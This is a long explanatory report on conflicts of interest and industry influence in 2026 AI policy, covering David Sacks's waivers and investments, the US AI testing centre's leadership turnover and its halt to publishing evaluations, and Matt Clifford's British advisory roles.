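The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the code remains the main voluntary way to meet them. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply (DLA Piper, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

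By May 2026 EU lawmakers were preparing to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses as part of a package called the digital omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blamed the package largely on lobbying by big technology companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*. Breton told the inquiry that he had never seen lawmakers reopen such laws so soon. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy had asked for a law that regulated uses and left models to voluntary codes, but the Act's binding rules for models took effect before its rules for high-risk uses.

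## Technology investors in the Trump White House

David Sacks, an American venture capitalist, ran AI policy in Donald Trump's White House from January 2025 while still a partner in his own investment firm. He thought people were exaggerating the danger of an AI catastrophe, and he worked to remove restrictions on AI companies. The administration mostly took the same position until the spring of 2026, when a new model from Anthropic alarmed some of the administration's most senior officials.

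### A part-time post

Sacks worked at PayPal with Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, and founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017. In 2024 he hosted a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his house in San Francisco, and that December Trump named him "AI and crypto czar". His main colleague on AI was Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser who had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that had warned the House of Lords about a "government-protected cartel" of large developers. Its co-founder, Marc Andreessen, said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time at Trump's Florida estate helping to choose staff. *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to the administration's AI policy, presents Krishnan's appointment as a result of Andreessen's help but gives no evidence that Andreessen proposed him.

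Sacks served without pay as a "special government employee". People with this status may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365-day period and can keep a paid outside job. Sacks had agreed to join only if he could stay at Craft, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). He planned to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge".

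That plan left him almost no margin, because half of a year's 260 or so working days is 130. Any day with more than trivial government work counts, so a few busy days of calls from California could have put him over the limit. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to ask him how many days he had worked (Senator Warren's office, 2025). By their count, 167 working days had passed since the inauguration. The White House had said that it counted only the days on which Sacks did his government job, but it had not published a total. The law limits days of work, not time in the post. The Revolving Door Project's objection that he stayed until March 2026, well over 130 days after his appointment, therefore does not prove a breach.

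### The ethics waivers

The criminal conflict-of-interest statute would have required Sacks to recuse himself from much of his job, so the White House granted him two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI.

David Warrington, the White House counsel, signed Sacks's crypto waiver on 5 March 2025. The Lever reported that it waived any conflict "regarding particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. Such matters include rules for a whole industry but not broader national policy, so the waiver let Sacks help write the rules for crypto companies while he owned shares in some of them.

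Warren described Warrington's reasoning in a letter to the Office of Government Ethics (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. His remaining shares in private crypto companies, which were hard to sell, made up less than 3.8% of his investments. Warrington accepted that Sacks's work could change the value of these shares but judged them "not so substantial" that they would affect Sacks's integrity.

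Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University who specialises in government ethics, pointed out in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) that the waiver gave percentages but no dollar amounts. For someone with $1 billion in investments, 3.8% would be $38 million. Clark called the arrangement "graft", and later told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" meant to let Sacks profit from his position, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The waiver allowed Sacks to act despite his holdings, but it does not prove that anyone intended him to profit.

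Sacks answered that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. He would not have needed a waiver if he had no conflicting interests. And Warrington recorded only that he had consulted the office, adding that the decision belonged to the White House. Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier.

The AI waiver went online on 13 June 2025, according to Axios (2025). Sacks was selling his stakes in the largest AI developers and cloud companies, including xAI, Meta and Amazon. The White House let him keep hundreds of smaller stakes, most of them in what it classed as software or hardware companies. In its view, many of the software companies did not yet use AI "in their core business in any material way", though many probably would in future. This was a weak basis for a waiver with no obvious end date, because software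 companies were adopting AI very quickly.

In Britain, Ian Hogarth gave up his personal interest in the companies closest to his taskforce's work. The same terms would have been much harder on Sacks, whose policies could affect almost any software company. He would have had to give up most of his holdings through Craft or turn down the job.

### Counting his investments

On 30 November 2025, The New York Times reported that Sacks still held 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft, based on its count from his financial disclosures. At least 449 were in companies with ties to AI. The White House had listed 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although they advertised AI products or services. Forty-one had "AI" in their names. Palantir, which sells AI tools to governments and companies, was listed as "software as a service".

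The White House said that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, "over 99 percent" of the holdings that might raise concerns. That figure and the newspaper's count could both be right, since the White House used a narrower definition of which holdings might do so. The filings omit the value of his remaining stakes, so the newspaper's count does not show how much money was involved. Hundreds of small holdings in start-ups could be worth less than one large holding in Meta.

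Sacks called the article an "anti-truth" hit job by liberal media, according to SpaceDaily, and hired a law firm that specialises in defamation. On his podcast, *All-In*, he said he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars "at a substantial cost to my net worth". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I am grateful we have him." Sacks may well have lost money by taking the job, since he gave up shares in several leading AI companies during a boom. Outsiders cannot check this because his filings do not date the sales.

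The newspaper looked for companies that had benefited from Sacks's policies or his position. Each of its examples shows a financial interest, but none shows how much he personally made.

| Company | Sacks's tie | What happened in 2025 | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo, which provides crypto services | Craft owned 7.8% | Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, that Sacks had promoted; BitGo advertised that its service fitted the law and filed to go public | Sacks's spokeswoman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo |
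| Anduril, a defence company | Investment | Sacks helped to write a plan that encouraged military AI; Anduril announced a $159 million Army contract | The company said its relationship with the Army came before the plan |
| Vultron, which makes AI software for government contractors | Craft invested | It announced $22 million of funding and mentioned Sacks's White House role | Its chief executive said it had secured the money before Sacks took office |
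| Glue, a workplace chat company | Co-founder and board member | It announced $20 million of funding, some of it from Craft | Sacks's spokeswoman said the funding was complete in 2024 and the rules let him stay on the board |

BitGo is the most direct case. Sacks worked to get the law through Congress while his firm, Craft, owned part of BitGo, which served the stablecoin business that the law was likely to enlarge. Craft's stake was worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Craft gave up the stake in 2026, but does not give the price or Sacks's share of it. The waiver made his work on the law legal. Whether he would have backed the law without the stake can only be inferred, but he had plenty of other reasons to back it, since supporting crypto was the president's policy.

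Sacks could also earn money from *All-In*. The newspaper estimated that ticket sales at the podcast's annual conference rose from roughly $15 million to $21 million in his first year in government, and his spokeswoman confirmed that he could share in them. In July 2025 *All-In* planned to host an AI summit in Washington with Trump as the main speaker, and it asked potential sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, insisted on a co-host. The spokeswoman said that the reception never took place and that the podcast lost money on the event.

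### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks believed that the United States was in a race with China and that regulation could cause it to lose. In June 2026 he put the American lead at only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Vice President JD Vance had expressed the same priorities at the Paris summit in February 2025, saying that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

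In November 2025 Sacks wrote that so many Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion on spreading fear (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He took this claim from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups that worked on existential risk or wanted strict rules for AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Sacks also cited a survey in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

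Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum held this view. It said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a more damaging objection to the claim that the donors' money had created public distrust of AI. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the money had created the distrust, people would presumably be more afraid of extinction.

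Weiss-Blatt's research supports the claim that a few donors paid for much of the organised work on existential risk, but it does not establish that they changed public opinion. China and the United States differ in many ways besides donor spending, and Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the billionaires Sacks blamed, lost his fortune just before ChatGPT came out. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who is not an effective altruist, also wanted to pause work on superintelligence. He told NPR that he had a bigger problem with Sacks's judgment than with his conflicts of interest.

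In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, Sacks also accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later that the company agreed with the administration on most AI policy, and quoted Vance with approval. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company would have preferred a single national standard to state laws. SB 53, the Californian safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, at least for that law. Fortune reported that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, took Anthropic's side.

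Sacks was making Stigler's argument about barriers to entry, but he owned stakes in hundreds of companies that might benefit from weaker rules. Those stakes do not prove him wrong about Anthropic, just as the donors' shares in Anthropic do not prove them wrong about extinction.

### Who gained from the policies

Nvidia had the most to gain from looser rules on chip exports. Sacks worked to remove Biden-era restrictions on foreign sales. In May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts thought Nvidia might earn as much as $200 billion from it, according to The New York Times. Some White House officials feared that China, which has close relations with the Emirates, would get access to the technology.

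In July Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went to the Oval Office to argue for direct chip sales to China. They thought the American ban was helping Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor, by sending it customers. Before the meeting ended, Trump agreed to allow the sales. Nvidia gained less than it first appeared to, because a year later China was still stopping its own companies from buying the chips, according to the Revolving Door Project.

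Sacks's spokeswoman said none of his holdings benefited from the Emirates deal. The Revolving Door Project writes that he had invested in the company that makes Nvidia's chips, but does not say how much he invested or whether he had sold. The New York Times reasoned that spreading Nvidia's technology would expand the whole AI industry and so help his portfolio. This is plausible, but the link is too indirect to show that he gained. The decision went against Anthropic, which wanted to keep the export controls.

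The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks co-wrote, promised faster permits for data centres and chip factories and more use of AI across the federal government. Cloud companies, chip makers and defence start-ups stood to gain. Sacks had investments in Anduril and in two drone companies, Firestorm Labs and Swarm Aero. His spokeswoman said that including military AI in the plan was an "obvious idea".

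On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too onerous. States had passed more than 100 AI laws by then, mostly about deepfakes or transparency. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the order for months. Andreessen called the differing state laws "a startup killer". Sacks had proposed the idea several times before Trump accepted it. The likely beneficiaries were large developers and the start-ups in which Craft and Andreessen Horowitz had invested, all of which would save the cost of complying with many different laws.

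According to the Revolving Door Project, Bloomberg reported that Andreessen Horowitz had influenced the order's contents. That would be better evidence of company influence than Krishnan's former job at the firm. The order could not override any state law; only Congress or the courts could do that. The White House sent Congress a proposed national framework in March 2026, but Congress had not overridden any state laws by July.

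### The change of course in 2026

Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and Wiles helped reopen talks with Anthropic. Only about two months earlier, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to loosen its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

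In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. It had also renegotiated the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements built on work begun under Biden, although the Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling most of his AI safety policy. The government was also becoming a bigger customer. That month eight leading AI companies agreed to put their systems on the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

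White House officials were meanwhile considering an executive order on new models. Some options included a formal government review before release, while some officials wanted the government to have early access to the models but no power to block them. According to the Revolving Door Project, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks persuaded Trump to drop a stricter version in May. Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies that the order would have covered. If this is right, Sacks still had considerable influence two months after he gave up his post.

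Trump signed a milder order on 2 June that directed agencies to work with AI companies on the security of important new models. Sacks praised it in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). He wrote that people had feared an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but that the order "expressly forbids" new licensing.

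Within about two weeks the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter imposing them after Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic but also develops its own models, raised safety concerns about the company with Bessent. The controls required the company to block foreign users from its two leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the latter a version for general use, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Anthropic took both offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the result as effectively a licensing regime that might later reach other developers.

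Days after the letter, Lutnick held meetings alongside the G7 summit about wider access to advanced models, and the administration later reversed the controls. The episode fits poorly with Sacks's theory of regulatory capture, because the first company to suffer from the new approach was Anthropic, which he had accused of wanting regulation for its own advantage. Anthropic had asked for rules on frontier AI, but this was a sudden order from a cabinet secretary that applied to Anthropic alone.

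Krishnan was due to leave at the end of June. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with both men on overriding state laws, began arguing for their position inside the White House.

### The president's advisers in late 2026

Sacks remained an outside adviser. In July he opposed proposals to restrict Chinese models, which American businesses were using because they cost far less. He said such a ban would mainly benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open-source competition. In August he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue driving licences in many American states. Fortune responded that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. By September he thought fear of AI was "becoming a panic", as he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

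That month Trump announced he would appoint a new AI czar. In *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, Gold (2026) saw this as an attempt to repair the industry's reputation after weeks of bad publicity. She expected little to change, because the administration had usually argued that the leading developers could police themselves.

On 4 October Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Clayton had been a federal prosecutor and had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), whereas Sacks had come from venture capital. Clayton was to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that included Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*,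 2026). Vance had been a technology investor himself and once worked for Thiel, and Sacks had given $1 million to support his Senate campaign. Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The investors kept a formal place on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump named its first members on 25 March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). Sacks co-chairs it with Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, who was once chief of staff at Thiel's investment firm. By the Revolving Door Project's count, 12 of the council's 13 members in July were executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. They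 included Andreessen, whose firm has backed OpenAI, xAI and more than 100 other AI companies, and Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, who has invested in the Stargate data centre project with OpenAI. The council writes reports and recommendations for the president but cannot make rules.

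## Who runs the US government's AI testing centre

A small centre at the Commerce Department tests new AI models, while Trump's science council writes reports about AI. The centre has had three names: the US AI Safety Institute from November 2023, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026. In 2024 critics objected that one of its leaders belonged to a movement that feared AI. By late 2026 they worried more about the White House's control over the centre. Addressing the first concern can worsen the second, because officials who can remove a director for having worked at an AI company can also remove one whose findings they dislike.

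### Paul Christiano and the reported revolt

The institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 order, and the Commerce Department put it inside its standards agency, NIST. In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety.

Christiano had strong technical qualifications. At OpenAI he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it to give the kind people prefer. Developers used this method to turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT. His Alignment Research Center later ran some of the earliest tests of models for dangerous abilities.

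He also had unusually close ties to the companies. He was a former housemate of Dario Amodei and, like Jason Matheny, one of the original trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left the trust in April 2024 to join the institute, going directly from helping to oversee a company to working for the body that would test its models, although the trustee role was not meant to be a financial tie.

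The reported staff protest was about his beliefs. In March 2024, before the appointment was official, the technology site VentureBeat cited anonymous sources in reporting that NIST employees were in revolt over it. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* repeated the story a week later as "a mutiny brewing". According to the article, staff had found out that Raimondo was fast-tracking a man who saw a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity.

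This evidence is thin, because the Daily Beast had the story second-hand and called people who worry about extinction "new age ideologues". It also simplified Christiano's view. A post reproduced in the article gives his estimate as a 50% chance of "doom" once AI systems are as intelligent as humans, which is a narrower claim than the article's. Some employees probably objected, but it is unclear how many, or whether the hurried hiring bothered them as much as his opinions.

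Christiano kept his job through the controversy and was still head of AI safety in July 2026, under an administration whose former AI czar blamed "doomers" for the public's distrust of AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counted him among the strongest technical talent in Washington. Coefficient Giving has funded both Transformer and Christiano's old centre, so this praise is not entirely independent.

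### What the testers need from the companies

The centre's staff test models mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or helping someone to make a biological weapon. A finished chatbot usually refuses dangerous requests, so testing the public version mainly shows how well it refuses, rather than what it could do if someone got round the refusals. Staff therefore need access that only the developer can give, and developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

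No law requires a company to take part. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, reached the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported when she left in February 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. As The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* pointed out, the centre relies on the goodwill of the companies it is meant to scrutinise. A developer unhappy with its treatment could send its next model late or not at all, so the testers have a reason to stay on good terms with companies. There is no public evidence that any company has threatened to delay or withhold a model.

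The centre's testing can be limited when a developer doesn't fully cooperate. In July 2026, its staff and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, about a week after its release. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5.

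Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute in 2025 and gave its staff new duties. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, they would be the industry's main point of contact in government and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. The same small group was now supposed to find faults in American models and defend their makers abroad. Replacing the director would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the centre's instructions.

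The centre also has little funding. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million to spend over two years, which makes about $15 million for 2026. According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. In their published safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British testers with finding several weaknesses and the Americans with none. That comparison may be unfair, because the Americans could have passed on their findings privately.

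### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the centre. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to unnamed people quoted in a Washington Post report that Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises. The department gave a milder account to the conservative news site The Daily Signal. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose somebody else, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

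Burns, who came from Anthropic, arrived less than two months after the Pentagon broke with the company and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Within hours of the break, OpenAI signed the contract that Anthropic had refused, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

The White House may have dropped Burns over a conflict of interest or over this quarrel. The conflict was real. Under federal ethics rules, officials must generally stay out of matters involving a company they worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency gives them permission. Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic, and its new Mythos model was probably the most urgent one for the centre to assess that month. A director who had to leave that assessment to a deputy would have been much less useful. Even if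 Burns had received permission to take part, outsiders could have suspected him of going easy on former colleagues.

But the administration's quarrel with Anthropic explains more of what happened. The Post's sources said officials were concerned that Burns came from a company that had been fighting the administration, and Slashdot's summary mentions no objection to his time at OpenAI. The Commerce Department presumably knew his employment history when it chose him. He had also given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, according to Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI. Ball thought it was obvious that Burns had lost the post because of his tie to Anthropic and called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal", though he seems to have been inferring the motive. The same White House had let David Sacks keep hundreds of technology investments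 under a waiver, so it could have found a way to handle a researcher who had already given up his shares.

A third explanation is hurt pride or poor coordination. One of the Post's sources said some senior White House figures had not heard about the choice in advance. They might have objected to almost anyone with a controversial CV whom the department hired without asking them.

Government records could largely settle whether Burns was removed over conflicts of interest or over the quarrel. If conflicts were the reason, the records should include advice from ethics lawyers, a discussion of which tests Burns would have to avoid, and perhaps an offer to let him stay on those terms. If it was the quarrel, that week's messages between the White House and the department would be about Anthropic and hardly mention his finances. Appointing a new director straight from OpenAI or xAI would also be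 hard to reconcile with a principled objection to company ties. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to provide, by 1 September, the "specific justifications" for removing Burns (Khanna, 2026).

Current evidence suggests that the quarrel is the more likely reason. It is also more worrying for the centre's work, because political pressure can bias tests against a developer as well as in its favour. A director who saw a predecessor lose the job over a company's poor relations with the president might hesitate to report that the company's models were safe.

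### Shares, salaries and the shortage of candidates

Burns's removal probably made it harder to hire the next expert. Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000 a year, far less than a leading researcher can earn at an AI developer. Candidates from the companies usually also own shares, which they may have to sell or partly forfeit when they leave. US law lets officials who are required to sell postpone the capital gains tax if they put the money into Treasury bonds or diversified funds, but they still miss any later gains on the shares. Burns gave up his stock about seven months before Anthropic listed on the stock market.

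Such a loss is easier to accept for several years of influential work than for four days. A researcher now has to consider that they may lose the job after making a sale they can't undo.

Relaxing the rule on shares would bring in more candidates, but then a director could profit from giving a company a good report. If a nonprofit paid part of the salary, as Georgetown did for Ben Buchanan, the centre would take on the donor's interests in place of the company's. Higher public pay would avoid both problems, but a few senior researchers at AI company salaries could use up much of a $10 million budget.

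The other option is to hire people from outside the industry, which is what the department did next.

### Chris Fall and the halt to publication

Chris Fall directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. According to Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, he had also worked at the White House science office and been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. None of these posts tied him to an AI company, but this did little to protect the centre from the White House.

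In May the Commerce Department deleted the web page announcing that month's testing agreements without explaining why. In June, less than seven weeks after Fall's selection, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out Trump's new executive order on AI. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's article. The testers could keep working and sharing their results inside the government.

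The officials were cautious because they worried that people would use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker choose one. Trump's order also set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and assigned it to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. Some officials complained that a new group was getting work the centre already did, so the halt may partly have resulted from a dispute over who should do that work.

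Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, on 26 June to object. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA had an important role and asked for the centre's research to be published "to the extent possible". He thought this work helped other researchers, and that the centre's reports on Chinese models such as DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre earlier that month. Its support does not show whether the centre was tough or soft, because a developer might reasonably prefer a small office of specialists it knows to a secret process run by the intelligence services.

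The centre still published some of its research, although the Associated Press later wrote that it had "stopped publishing its research". It released an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, on 17 July (NIST, 2026) and one of Kimi K3 six days later. Its news page at NIST also lists a later item on GLM-5.3 and new draft guidance for people who test AI. Since the halt, the page has listed no evaluation of a named American model, and the Kimi K3 assessment refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The public therefore learned very little from the centre about the American models that most Americans use, though it could still read about the dangers of Chinese ones.

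The reports on Chinese models may have become narrower too. Khanna complained that the latest ones no longer covered censorship and propaganda, although Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to study these and publish its findings "as appropriate".

The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, days after Fall's office tested the model in question, but the test results seem to have had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer. Fall then held technical meetings in Washington, Axios reported, while cabinet members handled the negotiations.

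Fall resigned on 20 July, about three months after taking the job. The department gave no reason to Rozen, who covered his departure for Reuters. A department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was "always intended to be temporary". The department's April statement had not suggested this, presenting Fall as the next director, with the scientific leadership to ensure that America led the world in evaluating frontier models. Khanna's letter treated Fall as another official whom the White House had "abruptly ousted", but the reports of his departure do not establish either account.

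Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

### Reporting to the White House

The centre's third name was in use by 12 October. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and NIST's draft guidance now uses "SI" instead of "AI". Who directs the centre has also changed, which matters more than the name.

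On the same day, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. If that is right, they had a say in running it around the time Burns arrived and left, and well before Cairncross helped to stop its reports. It would also explain why Budd wrote to them and only copied Lutnick.

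The Associated Press reported a looser arrangement on 8 November, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two news reports differ on how formal the change was, but they agree on its direction and appear to use different sources. Formally, the centre remained part of the Commerce Department.

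Some people saw an advantage in this, because staff who work near the president may get more money and attention, and the centre had been short of both in June. Critics feared that officials would alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. No published evidence shows that anyone has changed a test result, but a change would be difficult to detect because the centre no longer publishes evaluations of American models. The White House framework for evaluating frontier models is also secret, according to *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

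White House control does not keep the industry out either. Kratsios used to work for Thiel, and Trump has asked the science council, whose members include many AI investors, for a report on AI's risks. A centre that answers to these officials could be closer to the industry than it was under a former Anthropic researcher who had given up his shares.

Members of Congress have considered establishing the centre in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June, would write the centre's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors, which the leading developers would have to use. Either bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but the White House could still do most of what it did in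 2026 unless a law also protected the director from dismissal and let the centre publish without permission.

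## Matt Clifford, from Downing Street to Anthropic

Matt Clifford advised two British prime ministers on AI, chaired a public research agency and invested in dozens of technology companies. In September 2026 he went to work for Anthropic. He wanted to keep a public post while working there, unlike Collin Burns, who had left the company to take one.

### From the safety summit to the growth plan

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a London venture capital firm that helps people start technology companies and invests in them. In 2022 Boris Johnson's government made him the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA funds high-risk science and was meant to work "at speed with minimal bureaucracy", according to the UK government's *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*.

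In 2023 Clifford helped design the AI taskforce and spent three months preparing the Bletchley summit as Rishi Sunak's representative. He urged people at an effective altruism conference to join the government. After the summit he became vice-chair of the new AI Safety Institute's advisory board.

Labour won the July 2024 election. Seventeen days after Keir Starmer took office, the government appointed Clifford to lead a review of how Britain could profit from AI. The appointment lasted six weeks, according to *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), a register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers published the resulting AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025 and accepted all 50 of its recommendations. Clifford became Starmer's AI opportunities adviser the same day.

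The plan called for at least twenty times more public computing capacity by 2030, zones where developers could build data centres faster, a national library of public data, and a new unit to give Britain a stake in frontier AI. It led to a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which the government set up in 2026, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role*. Safety was now a small part of his advice, although the plan recommended that ministers keep supporting the AI Safety Institute and expand it.

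His business interests cannot explain this shift on their own, because he was a technology investor throughout. The prime minister had changed from Sunak, who wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety, to Starmer, who had made economic growth his priority and asked for a plan about opportunities. Ministers also moved the same way in decisions that Clifford did not make. In February 2025 they removed "safety" from the institute's name, which Fortune (2025) interpreted as part of an effort to align with President Trump.

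Clifford's interests may still have affected the details. Investors in British AI start-ups gain when the government spends on computing power and is eager to buy the start-ups' products. Ministers had chosen an investor to tell them how to make the industry grow, so his outlook probably helped him get the job. But to show that his holdings swayed the plan, a critic would need to find a recommendation that helped his own companies more than a minister seeking growth would have wanted. The newsletter Democracy for Sale, which examined his interests closely, did not report one.

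### His investments and the conditions on them

By February 2025 Clifford had declared direct investments in 40 companies, four more through a partnership, and stakes in six private funds. Several of the companies worked on AI or supplied computing power for it, including Helsing, a defence company in which Ian Hogarth had also invested, and the San Francisco Compute Company. Others had little to do with AI, such as Koru Kids, a childcare business. One of the funds belonged to Plural, Hogarth's venture capital firm. Clifford declared no investment in Anthropic, OpenAI or any other leading developer.

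Clifford was still chief executive of Entrepreneur First, advised another investment firm, and sat unpaid on the boards of several companies. He also declared that a relative was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the think tank that led the 2023 "Frontier AI Regulation" proposal. The relative had worked in the science department on secondment.

The register sets out 15 conditions for his post as Starmer's adviser. The main ones required him to:

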